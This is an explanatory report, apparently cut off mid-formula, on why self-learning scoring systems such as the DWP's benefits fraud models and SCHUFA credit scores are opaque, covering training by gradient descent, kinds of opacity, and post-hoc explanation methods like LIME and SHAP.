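# Opacity in self-learning decision systems: why their users cannot see the reasons for an output

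## What a self-learning system is and what keeps its users from seeing its reasons

A self-learning computer system is opaque when a person can see what went into it and what came out, but not why the input led to the output. For example, a caseworker in a benefits office sees a new claim with a risk score of 87 out of 100 and no explanation. She has the claimant's file, but she does not know whether the score comes from the rent, the postcode, a missing payslip or some combination that no colleague would think of, and she has to decide today whether to hold up the payment. Doctors who read scans with software, recruiters with ranked lists of candidates and loan officers are in much the same position.

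The scene is simplified, but systems of this kind exist. Since about 2022, Britain's benefits department, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), has used an "Advances Model" to check requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the model is trained on past fraudulent claims and gives new claims a risk score, and staff review claims that score above a threshold. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) adds that the department pauses payment during the review and feeds the result back into the algorithm.

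Systems differ in what they show reviewers and in how far reviewers can change the result. According to *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, the legal campaign group Foxglove's account of a three-year investigation, caseworkers in one DWP system never see the score and receive a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases. The privacy group medConfidential (2020) quoted a council's housing-benefit policy under which an assessment officer could never lower a case's risk grade but could raise it with a senior colleague's approval.

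### Models, weights and training

A model is the function that turns an input into an output: a claim file goes in, a score comes out. Inside it are weights, the numbers that fix how much each part of the input counts. The perceptron of 1958, which the philosopher Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, uses as her simple case, takes a set of yes-or-no inputs, multiplies each by its weight and adds up the results. If the sum is over a threshold the output is 1, otherwise 0:

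output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > t, and 0 if not.

A system might use three inputs: rent above the local average, a change of address this year, and an earlier overpayment. If their weights are 2, 1 and 4, and the system flags a case when the total exceeds 4, it flags only cases with an earlier overpayment and at least one of the other two.

A program can set the weights 2, 1 and 4 through training, so nobody has to choose them. It starts from arbitrary weights. It then runs the model on past cases with recorded outcomes, measures how far the outputs are from those outcomes, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, often repeating these steps millions of times. This program, called the learning algorithm, is usually short, and specialists understand it well. The trained model, which scores the claim, is separate from the learning algorithm.

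Credit bureaus mostly want a probability rather than a yes or no. Logistic regression, a method much older than the current wave of AI, produces one by putting the weighted sum z through the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of −3 gives just under 5%. Gradient tree boosting builds a long series of small decision trees, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, uses both methods and describes both as learning from examples under human guidance.

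### A points rule and a fitted rule

Suppose the lending committee of a small savings bank writes its own rule for loans. An applicant gets 40 points for two years in the same job, 30 for three years without a missed payment and 20 for savings worth three months' rent, and loses 10 for each other loan application in the past year. The bank lends to applicants with at least 70 points. A woman who meets the job and payment conditions but has no savings and one other application gets 60 points, so the bank turns her down. She can follow every step of the decision. If the other application was a clerical error, she can point it out, and the corrected total of 70 gets her the loan. She can also argue that job changes should not count against an agency nurse, and the committee member who chose the 40 points can defend or change that number.

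Suppose the bank instead gives 200,000 old loan files to a learning algorithm. No one chooses the weight on job tenure; the algorithm sets it to a value that, given all the other weights, reduces the error on the old files. A boosted model with several hundred trees has no single weight for job tenure, so a change of job may greatly reduce one applicant's chance of a loan and have no effect on another's, depending on what else is in the file.

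A rule fitted to data can still be readable, as the new score from the German credit bureau SCHUFA shows. In March 2026, SCHUFA began replacing a score that had used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*, with one that uses twelve. It publishes the points for each criterion, so people can add up their own score on a scale from 100 to 999. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists all twelve, and their minimum points add up to 100 and their maximum points to 999.

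A person can therefore calculate their score by hand. For example, the published tables give a score of 783 to someone who has never missed a bill, has had an overdraft account for over twenty years, has no credit card, loan or mortgage, has passed an identity check, had one credit enquiry from an online shop in the past year, and moved house three months ago. If that person had instead stayed at an address where they had lived for twenty years, the score would be 877, 94 points higher. The tables also reveal oddities that no applicant could have found in the old score. By SCHUFA's figures, having no credit card is worth 24 points. A first card is worth nothing for six months, then 14 points, and after a year 23, one point less than having no card.

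The table is readable, but its contents are still based on patterns in past cases rather than on a committee's rule. SCHUFA justifies the address criterion by saying that "the statistics show" a higher risk of payment difficulties among people who moved recently. The table also helps only where companies use the new score. Jäger reports that about a quarter of the bureau's business partners were to adopt it at first, and banks not before 2028. In the meantime, an applicant may not know which score a lender has looked at.

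### Models that stand still and models that keep changing

Many models stop changing when training ends. Because their weights are fixed, the same input gets the same score a month later, and anyone investigating a decision can go back to the model that produced it. What a user types into a language model also usually changes only the input, not the weights. Developers replace these models from time to time with retrained versions.

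Other systems go on learning while in use. Müller (2025) points out in *Deep opacity in AI* that the patterns in the system change as new data or feedback comes in. The DWP's process, which feeds the outcome of each review back into the algorithm, can work either way, since an office can save up outcomes for a yearly retraining or let each one adjust the weights at once. The difference matters to a claimant who appeals, because if the weights changed between Monday's decision and Thursday's complaint, Monday's score can be explained only if somebody kept Monday's weights.

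### Secrecy, expertise and scale

In her 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity that people often confuse. The distinction matters here because each source has a different remedy.

Secrecy is the simplest cause of opacity. Big Brother Watch, a British civil-liberties group, describes a fraud-risk model from the software company Xantura that takes in a claimant's council tax band, number of children, age, gender and postcode profile, among other things. The supplier sets the weightings and keeps them secret, the model adds up the factors, and the claimant never learns the total. On this description, the rule is easy to understand. It has the same form as the savings bank's and is opaque only because someone withholds it. Governments also keep such rules secret. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* records that the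 DWP refused to release the criteria or code of a fraud-flagging system, saying that release would hamper crime detection. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity, whether the owner agrees to it or a court orders it despite a claim of trade secrecy.

Burrell's second source of opacity is a lack of technical expertise. The caseworker may not understand a score even if she can see the coefficients of the logistic regression that produced it, while a statistician could quickly tell her which parts of the file raised it. Training would solve this problem, as would access to someone who has had it.

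The third source of opacity is the scale and character of machine learning. Burrell traced it to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and the scale at which people reason. Particle physics illustrates this source without the first two. As Creel recounts, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider were considering deep learning to sort collision events, a process that keeps only about 100 of the 600 million detected each second. Although they had the code, the data and exceptional mathematical skill, they could not have reconstructed why the new algorithms kept one event and discarded another. Some of them called the prospect "a nightmare". Disclosure and training do not solve this problem, so the remaining options are to build a simpler model or settle for partial accounts of the complicated one.

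It follows that publishing the code, the most common demand, does less than people hope. Imagine that the DWP put everything online tomorrow: the training program, the final weights, even the old claims with the names removed. The secrecy would be gone, and that is worth something. Any programmer could enter the caseworker's claim, get the same 87, change the postcode and watch whether the number moves. But a large model would reach her as a file of perhaps millions of numbers, none of which means much apart from the others. (If the department released the code and kept the weights, she would have less still, because the code for training a fraud model is much like the code for training any other.)

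Creel borrows a test from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. A model passes if a person can take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. The savings bank's rule and the twelve-criterion score both pass. A boosted model with hundreds of trees fails in practice, even though every step is simple arithmetic. Creel thinks that passing may not be enough, since someone who has followed one file from start to finish still does not know how the model will treat the next one.

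### Opaque to whom

Opacity is a relation between a system and a person. In the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, which Müller quotes, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that are relevant to knowledge. For a scoring system, there are usually four parties to consider. The developer builds and trains the model, and an organisation such as a council or bank buys it. A professional user such as the caseworker receives the output and acts on it, and the affected person bears the consequences.

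Müller calls opacity "shallow" when only the people subject to a decision cannot see the reasons for it, as when a bank tells a customer that the system has decided, although the bank could find out why. He calls it "standard" when the experts cannot see the reasons either. His third grade, "deep" opacity, concerns what future analysis might extract from a body of data, and bears more on privacy than on the reasons for a score. The Xantura model's opacity would be shallow, and that of the collider's sorting algorithm would be standard.

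I think Creel's account, though less tidy, fits the cases better than this ranking, which suggests a single order with the developer at the top and the claimant at the bottom.

 She distinguishes three kinds of transparency, any of which a person can have without the others.

Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out, meaning the high-level rule that turns its inputs into outputs. A neural network is a model made of many simple units arranged in layers. Its developer knows the learning algorithm and can trace a new image through thousands of units to the final label, but does not know what rule the network learned. Even the developer, who has the most access to the system, therefore lacks functional transparency.

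Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements the algorithm. Cosmologists once ran the same model through two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and found previously unknown coding errors by comparing the results. Everyone involved had understood the algorithm, but the code had been doing something slightly different from it.

Run transparency is knowing what happened when a program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and input data it used. Creel's examples include cosmic rays that flip bits in balloon-borne telescopes, and scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Such scores often use the number of earlier arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, the arrest data skews the score. Detecting this requires knowing how the data was collected, because inspecting the algorithm or the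 code won't reveal it.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Learning algorithm, code, weights | The rule the model has learned; whether this claimant's data is right |
| Purchasing organisation | The supplier's description, scores across many cases | The code and weights; often the staff to check them |
| Professional user | The file, sometimes the score | How the file led to the score |
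| Affected person | The decision, and the facts of their own life | Nearly everything about the system, sometimes that a score exists |

The developer does not have the information in the last row. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a collection of complaints by the federation of German consumer organisations, includes the case of a man who disputed the recorded age of his home address. The bureau would correct it only if he supplied a registration certificate, which he had to pay for. He knew the formula and the true date, but the bureau did not tell him where this one piece of data in his score had come from, and nobody could have spotted the mistake by studying the model.

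### Cause, explanation and justification

A refused applicant who asks why may be asking for a cause, an explanation, or a justification. The cause of an output is whatever in the input and the model produced it. An explanation is an account of the cause that somebody gives to somebody else, and it can be incomplete or wrong. A justification is a reason why the decision was right. Müller argues that people who face an automated refusal want a justification, and that a causal account alone will not satisfy them.

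The new German score shows the gap between explaining a score and justifying it, because its explanation is about as good as explanations get. A recent move may lower a person's score, and the published table shows by exactly how many points. A consumer in Hesse nonetheless asked, in a complaint that vzbv reproduces, what his flat had to do with his finances. Another objected that a score which rewards an old credit card rewards living on borrowed money. Both understood the criterion and rejected it. Other complainants could not work out their score and got only general replies when they asked, so publishing the points had not explained the score to everyone. The federation collected striking cases from its advice centres between March and May 2026, and these do not show how common either complaint is.

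The bureau's answer about statistics is a sort of justification, but it rests on a correlation. A short stay at an address lowers the score, but it need not cause unpaid bills. Creel gives a parallel from political science, a 1978 model by Ray Fair in which a strong economy gets the governing party re-elected. The correlation held up fairly well, but researchers would not accept it as a satisfying theory until somebody could explain what produced it. A lender may not care about the explanation, since a correlation that holds is enough to price a loan, but an applicant who pays more because of what other recent movers did has more reason to care.

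The distinction determines how the caseworker can defend her decision. The score of 87 is a cause of her pausing the payment, but it does not yet justify the pause. Müller's aim is that the people who use a system should be able to explain the decisions they based on it. The caseworker could justify the pause without being able to explain the 87, for instance if she knew that most claims with such scores had turned out to be fraudulent. People disagree about whether a good record over many cases is reason enough to stop one person's money, and more detail about the model would not resolve that disagreement.

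One objection is that all this holds machines to a standard that people do not meet. Müller grants that human officials are often poor at explaining their decisions, and he cites work by John Zerilli and colleagues that finds a double standard here. He replies that nobody is asking for complete transparency, only for a level of justification that depends on the stakes. That level is very high for a court and low for a restaurant recommendation. This seems right, but it leaves open what level a benefits office should meet.

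### Systematic distortion and the two meanings of bias

A systematic distortion is an error or preference that goes in the same direction across many cases. Bathroom scales have one if they read two kilos heavy every morning, but not if they are off by two kilos in a random direction each time, although both kinds of scales can show the same figure on any single morning. Much of the literature calls this bias, which can be confusing because the word means any consistent error or preference in statistics but an unfair one in ordinary speech.

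Both uses of "bias" appeared in a British dispute after the head of Universal Credit conceded that its systems contained bias because, in words that Foxglove quotes, "you have to have bias to catch fraudsters". In the statistical sense this is almost true by definition, since a model that was no more likely to flag one kind of claim than another would be picking at random. Foxglove took the remark as an admission that the systems were unfairly hitting disabled people. Both could be right about the same model. For example, a model that flags self-employed claimants more often is biased in the statistical sense. Their claims may contain more errors, or the office may have found more because it spent years checking them harder. Even if their claims do contain more errors, it is debatable whether an honest self-employed claimant should wait longer for money.

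Some biases work through a proxy, an input that is correlated with something else and stands in for it. Big Brother Watch makes this complaint about the postcode profiles in the Xantura model, which can track ethnic background even though the model has no field for ethnicity. The Dutch childcare-benefit model used nationality itself as an input. The caseworker who sees a score of 87 cannot tell whether either is happening. She would need to know what the same claim would have scored with an address on a different street, and how scores are distributed across thousands of claims that she will never open.

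## Why training leaves no readable reasons

A department that wanted to tell the caseworker why a claim scored 87 could not look up the reason in the model. Training produces a long list of weights, which a program adjusts using only the size of the error on past cases. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the steps for neural networks, the focus of most of the debate about opacity. Boosted trees are trained differently, but each new tree is also built only from earlier errors.

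### Training step by step

Before training, people choose how many units the network has and how the units connect. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The program then gives every weight a random starting value, so the network's first outputs are noise.

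Next, the program runs a past claim with a known outcome through the network and measures the error with a loss function, a formula that turns the gap between output and outcome into a single number. One common loss is the squared difference. If the claim was fraudulent, recorded as 1, and the network outputs 0.7, the loss is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

The program now works out, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, and gradient descent means moving every weight a short way against its slope. For a single weight the step is

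wᵢ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = wᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ − η · ∂L/∂wᵢ

Here wᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the value of weight i after n steps, and L is the loss. The term ∂L/∂wᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, given the claim being processed and the current values of all the weights. The learning rate η (eta), a small number the developer chooses in advance, sets the length of the step. Because of the minus sign, the weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss.

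For example, a model might have only two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The first input is 1 if the claimant has recently moved, and the second is 1 if a payslip is missing. The weights start at 0.5 and 0.2, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first claim has both features and was fraudulent, so the output should be 1. It is 0.7, the slope for each weight is −2 × 0.3 = −0.6, and each weight goes up by 0.06, to 0.56 and 0.26. The same claim would now get 0.82. The second claim is from an honest person who has recently moved but has a payslip on file. The output is 0.56 when it should be 0, the slope for the first weight is 1.12, and that weight drops to 0.448. The second weight stays at 0.26 because its input was 0.

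The program repeats this for every claim, usually going through the whole collection many times. Developers then test the model on claims they kept out of training. If it does badly, they change the learning rate or the shape of the network and start again.

A department could save every correction. The log for the first weight would begin with a rise of 0.06 on a fraudulent claim and a fall of 0.112 on an honest one, and continue for millions of lines. It would contain no explanation of why people who have just moved might make more false claims, or any record of whether they do. The update formula has no term for a reason, and the final test measures only outputs. The procedure itself is well understood, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine-learning course often program it themselves.

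### Two networks with the same answers

Suppose an office wants to flag a file when exactly one of two documents, a payslip and a tenancy agreement, is missing. If both are missing, the office returns the file to the claimant as incomplete, so it needs no flag. Each document has one input, which is 1 if the document is missing and 0 if it is there.

The perceptron, which compares one weighted sum with a threshold, cannot carry out this rule. It flags the files with one missing document only if each weight is above the threshold, and it leaves the complete file unflagged only if the threshold is at least 0. But then the sum of the two weights is also above the threshold, so the perceptron flags the file with both documents missing. The model needs hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output, and nobody specifies in advance what a hidden unit should compute.

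Here are two networks with two hidden units each:

Network A: relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Network B: relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | A's hidden units | A's output | B's hidden units | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

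Both networks are right on all four possible files. Network A counts the missing documents and subtracts two for each one beyond the first. Network B responds to the difference between the two inputs, without counting. Since the squared loss is zero for both, every slope in the update formula is also zero, so training that reaches either network stays there.

The last row is a file that the old records did not contain. Suppose the office starts accepting scans and enters 0.5 for a document that is half legible. When both documents are half legible, A flags the file and B does not. A careful tester could easily miss this if she tried half-legible documents one at a time, because the two networks agree whenever at least one document is fully there or fully missing. When both are partly legible, A's score is always higher. Claimants with bad scanners would do worse under A, and the accuracy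 figures from the old files would not have shown this.

So correct outputs do not reveal which rule a model has learned, and equally accurate models can yield different explanations of the same decision. More testing would eventually separate A from B, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which more testing would not help. Its networks take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so running one over every pixel draws a picture that shows all of the network's behaviour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an earlier experiment with open-ended evolution. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

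The trained and evolved networks draw the same skull, but their hidden units differ. In the trained network, Kumar and colleagues found what they call a fractured entangled representation. Fractured means that the network handles a single concept in several disconnected pieces. Entangled means that things that should be independent affect one another, as if the units for hair colour in a portrait also changed the leaves in the background. The evolved network had much less of this, and changing its weights varied the skull in more sensible ways. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to work out a model's rule from its weights, or to correct one part of a model without disturbing the rest. That large models have the same disorder is a hypothesis, since the evidence comes from networks that each draw one image.

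Looking inside a single network may not settle what its rule is either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on the same exactly-one rule, which logicians call XOR. They searched for every circuit, meaning a part of the network that still gives all the right answers when the rest is removed, and found 85. They could interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in about 536 ways on average. This gave 45,543 interpretations in total, most of them incompatible with one another.

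When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Every network they tested had more than one. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number, but not to one. These were toy networks. They also acknowledge that someone who wants only to predict or steer a model may not need a unique explanation of it, but an official who has to give a claimant *the* reason for a decision is in a harder position.

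### Features without names

Language models and image classifiers have millions or billions of weights, too many for a person to search by hand. At one multiplication a second, a single pass through a billion weights would take more than thirty years. Even someone who followed every step would often not know what the steps meant.

Each number in the savings bank's points rule belongs to a named feature, such as job tenure. Philosophers call such a representation local. Representation in a neural network is usually distributed, meaning that many units help represent each feature and each unit helps represent many features. Suppose one hidden unit computes rent level plus number of recent moves, and another computes rent level minus number of recent moves. If their values are 5 and 1, the rent level is 3 and there were 2 moves. Neither unit alone represents rent level, so to recover it a person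 has to know that it is half the sum of the two values. The task is far harder with thousands of units and no such formula, though researchers have had some success in reading the internal activity of language models.

There may also be no word for what a group of units has learned to detect. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives an example from psychiatry. In the older approach, a psychiatrist helps choose the features the model will use, such as the thickness of the cortex, and researchers measure them in each brain scan. A convolutional network makes its own features. It slides a small grid of weights, set by training, across the scan, takes a weighted sum of the pixels under the grid at each position, and passes the resulting map to later layers. A psychiatrist may find that this map corresponds to nothing in her field.

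The best-known definitions of opacity come from work on computer simulations, before these networks became common. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its relevant elements, which is the definition Müller quotes. He calls the process *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all those elements. A developer looking at a network's billion weights is in this position.

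Both definitions concern the elements of a process. The later term "representational opacity", from *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* (Alvarado and Humphreys, 2017), concerns what a model's internal states stand for. In a passage that Ratti quotes, Alvarado and Humphreys describe representations with features that "do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts" and ask whether some of these might be permanently unknowable. The two kinds of opacity call for different remedies. A smaller network has fewer steps to follow, but it remains representationally opaque if its units still respond to combinations that no one has a name for.

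Ratti thinks this pessimism goes too far, because opacity hinders only some goals. Cancer researchers who want to know the mechanism of a tumour need to match the parts of a model to genes and processes, which they cannot do with a large model. Researchers who only want to sort tumours into types can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements, so the unnamed features do no harm. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, reach a similar view about astronomy, provided that other methods independently check the results. A benefits office has both kinds of goal. Choosing which claims to look at is a sorting task, and the office can check past choices to see how well the sorting works. Telling a claimant why her money has stopped is closer to the search for a mechanism.

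### Prediction opacity and learning opacity

So far this report has discussed prediction opacity, which means not knowing why a finished model gives a certain output for a certain input. People may also not understand how training produced the model, which is called learning opacity. The philosopher Anders Søgaard drew this distinction in 2023, using the names inference opacity and training opacity. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) quotes his definition of training opacity, which is that experts cannot say, on inspection, how the data gave rise to the weights. Stein and Raidl use the term learning opacity more broadly, for anything people do not understand about the course of training, such as why it converges quickly or slowly, or why it ends in one solution and not another.

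A model can have either kind of opacity without the other. The two-weight model above has no prediction opacity, since anyone can multiply the inputs by 0.448 and 0.26. But after training on 200,000 claims in random order, nobody could tell from a weight which claims had produced its value. A model made up of a million simple frequencies, such as the share of fraudulent claims that came from each street, has only prediction opacity, because it is easy to say where each number came from but nobody could follow how they all combine.

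Each kind of opacity is also a problem for different people. A claimant wants to know what in her file raised the score, and the history of the weights would help her little. A developer who finds that a model relies heavily on postcode needs to know whether this came from the old claims, the way staff recorded them or an accident of training, because each cause needs a different repair. For models retrained while in use, *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* adds "update opacity", which it treats as a subtype of inference opacity. A caseworker may have learned which claims tend to score high, but after an update she cannot tell which parts of that knowledge still hold.

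### What makes training hard to follow

Stein and Raidl argue that learning opacity comes from the nature of training and that full access to the code and data would not remove it. They treat training as a dynamical system, a mathematical model of how a state changes over time. The state is the full set of weights, and the update formula changes it at each step. They then check whether training has three properties that make natural systems such as weather hard to understand: sensitivity to the starting point, feedback, and sensitivity to outside conditions.

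A formula from population biology shows how a small change in the starting point can lead to a very different result. The formula repeatedly replaces a number x, between 0 and 1, with 4x(1 − x). The tenth result is 0.53049 if x starts at 0.51 and 0.99577 if it starts at 0.52. In training, the starting point is the set of initial weights, which the program draws at random. Stein and Raidl focus on the distribution from which it draws them. They cite experiments from 2010 by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, in which changing only the range of that distribution changed the error on test cases by up to 12%. In later work by Kaiming He and colleagues, a network learned its task with one spread of starting weights and failed to learn it with another.

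The network in the 2010 experiments used a function that flattens out for large inputs. If the starting weights push many units onto the flat part, the slopes in the update formula are close to zero, so those weights hardly change.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because changing the range rescales all the weights at once, a much larger intervention than a change from 0.51 to 0.52. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that the argument depends on what counts as a small change. Both groups of experimenters also worked out formulas for choosing a good spread, and common machine-learning software now uses such formulas by default. People have therefore explained this sensitivity and largely brought it under control. Still, developers often cannot predict how a new choice of starting weights will turn out, which is what Stein and Raidl mean by a lack of pragmatic understanding.

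The update formula creates feedback among the weights. The slope for each weight depends on the current values of all the others, so changing one weight changes the slopes for the rest. In the two-weight example, the first claim raised the first weight by 0.06. If the second weight had started at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the output would have been 0.9 and the first weight would have risen by only 0.02. A person therefore cannot explain how one weight reached its value without also tracing the others.

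Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers have no manageable formula for the path of the weights in a realistic network. Researchers therefore run the training and observe it, which brings the problems of experimental work. Stein and Raidl cite a 2024 review by Moritz Herrmann and colleagues, who found that machine-learning experiments often favour the result the researchers hope for, that key concepts lack clear definitions, and that some findings do not replicate. But feedback alone cannot explain the lack of a formula, because the two-weight model has the same feedback, and statisticians have known how to calculate its best-fitting weights directly since the early nineteenth century. The difficulty arises when feedback combines with the bends that functions such as relu put into a network.

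A model must be sensitive to its training data to learn anything, but a small change in the data can have a disproportionate effect, and the order of the examples can matter too. In a 2009 experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. They began with easy examples (squares, circles and equilateral triangles) and then switched to more varied ones. How well the network did on new images depended on when they switched. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang altered one training image so slightly that a person could not see the change, and the retrained model reversed its answers on 16 of 30 test images.

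For a benefits office, this would mean that one old claim could affect the scores of many new claimants without anyone noticing. Koh and Liang, however, calculated their alteration to cause those errors. Their result shows that such changes exist and that a person looking at the data will not spot them, but not that an ordinary typing mistake in one file would have a similar effect.

### Whether the opacity is irreducible

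Stein and Raidl conclude that all three properties are fundamental to this way of learning. They reason that removing these properties would change how the systems learn, so some opacity may be irreducible. They add that reducing opacity by any means other than building interpretable models from the start "might be a pipe dream".

Researchers who work on the theory of training are more hopeful. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that the update rule is known exactly and that an experimenter can record every weight and every slope at every step. They think the obstacle is complexity, so they want a theory of coarse quantities, such as how the error falls as a model grows, rather than of individual weights. Physics similarly describes a gas by its temperature and pressure.

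Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of tape, and nobody would know how to find turbulence or temperature in it. Nobody would know how to find the reasons for an output in the complete log of a training run either. But people understand a good deal about water because they found the right coarse quantities to measure, and the same may be possible for training.

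*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) gives a good example of such a quantity in training. In a simple case, a single weight is at distance x from the bottom of a valley-shaped loss, ½Sx², where S measures how sharply the valley curves. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weight jumps from side to side but settles down. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, and the jumps grow: 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375. The jumps grow whenever S is above 2/η, which is 20 here.

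In real networks, the curvature typically climbs to 2/η and then hovers around it, although by this reasoning training should fail whenever the curvature goes above that value. The weights begin to swing back and forth, the error rises for a while, and the swings push the curvature back down. The exact zigzag path is very hard to analyse. Cohen and colleagues averaged out the swings and derived an equation for the smooth curve that remains, which they call the central flow. The equation accurately predicted the smoothed course of the error for several practical kinds of network.

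This reduces learning opacity, because a puzzling behaviour now has an explanation and a numerical prediction. However, the result only covers training in which every step uses all the data, whereas developers normally use small random batches. Why the curvature climbs is also still unexplained. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) has since derived the central flow as a formal limit of gradient descent, but notes that gradient descent in deep learning still lacks theoretical understanding.

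The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Even Stein and Raidl call the search for the right level of coarse-graining promising, and they note that biologists can describe the size of a predator population without following each hunt. Their case for irreducibility is plausible for the exact path of the weights, but central flows are a good reason to doubt it for coarser facts about training.

Getting from there to the pipe dream remark takes a bigger step, because the remark also covers prediction opacity. How hard a finished model is to read depends on its weights, not on how they came about. If someone drew the same weights by luck, without any training, the model would be just as hard to understand. The department can therefore study what produced the 87 without knowing the history of the weights, for instance by running the claim again with a different postcode.

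A good theory of how the error falls would also not let the caseworker see what the postcode contributed. A coarse theory would help her if it predicted which sort of rule training tends to produce, because a developer could then expect network B, say, and know what would happen to half-legible documents. Simon and colleagues cite tendencies shared across different networks as part of their evidence that a theory is on its way, but a benefits office is still a long way from being able to use those tendencies to identify which of the two networks it has bought.

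## Explanations computed after the decision

Post-hoc explanation methods extend the test of changing a claimant's postcode and rerunning the claim, often by running thousands of altered claims. A separate program computes the explanation after the model has produced its output, and many of these programs need no access to the model's weights. Some methods produce a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for one output. Others produce a counterfactual explanation, which names a change in the input that would have changed the output. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the output, and an explanation can sound right without being faithful.

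### A straight line near one claim

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that uses a simple formula to approximate a complicated model near one case. The formula may describe the model well there because a short enough piece of a curve is nearly straight.

To explain the 87, LIME would start by listing parts of the claim that a person can understand, such as the high rent, the recent move and the missing payslip. It would then make several thousand copies of the claim with random parts switched off (an average rent in place of the high one, for instance) and run each copy through the model. Finally, it would fit a weighted sum of a few features to the resulting scores, with copies that resemble the real claim counting for more. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this quantity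 as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the real model's output for an altered copy z, π(z) measures how close the copy is to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g short.

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models that people could already read, which used at most ten words to classify any product review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. It also exposed a flaw in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. Its accuracy was 57.3% on websites about the same two subjects.

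Another test used a classifier deliberately trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to tell the two animals apart by the background. Of 27 graduate students who looked at ten of its answers, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw explanations of its answers, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The method fails where the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case. One example is the rule that flags a file when exactly one of two documents is missing. For a file with both missing, the four possible copies get outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 0. If all four count equally, the best-fitting line is flat, and LIME gives both documents a weight of zero although nothing else affects the output. If nearer copies count more, both weights are negative, which correctly implies that supplying one document raises the output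 but wrongly implies that supplying both does too. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest reporting how well the line fits alongside the explanation.

### Dividing the credit

LIME weights its copies by a rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted a principled way to assign credit and used the Shapley value, a 1953 method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every order in which the team could have assembled. In their method, SHAP, the members are the input features and the winnings are the model's output.

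Suppose a lender's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 0.10 with no information about her, 0.30 with only her income, 0.20 with only her postcode, and 0.60 with both. If income is added first, it raises the estimate by 0.20, and postcode then raises it by 0.30. If postcode is added first, it raises the estimate by 0.10, and income then raises it by 0.40. The average contributions are 0.30 for income and 0.20 for postcode, which together account for the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.60.

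With n features, the formula for the credit φᵢ of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

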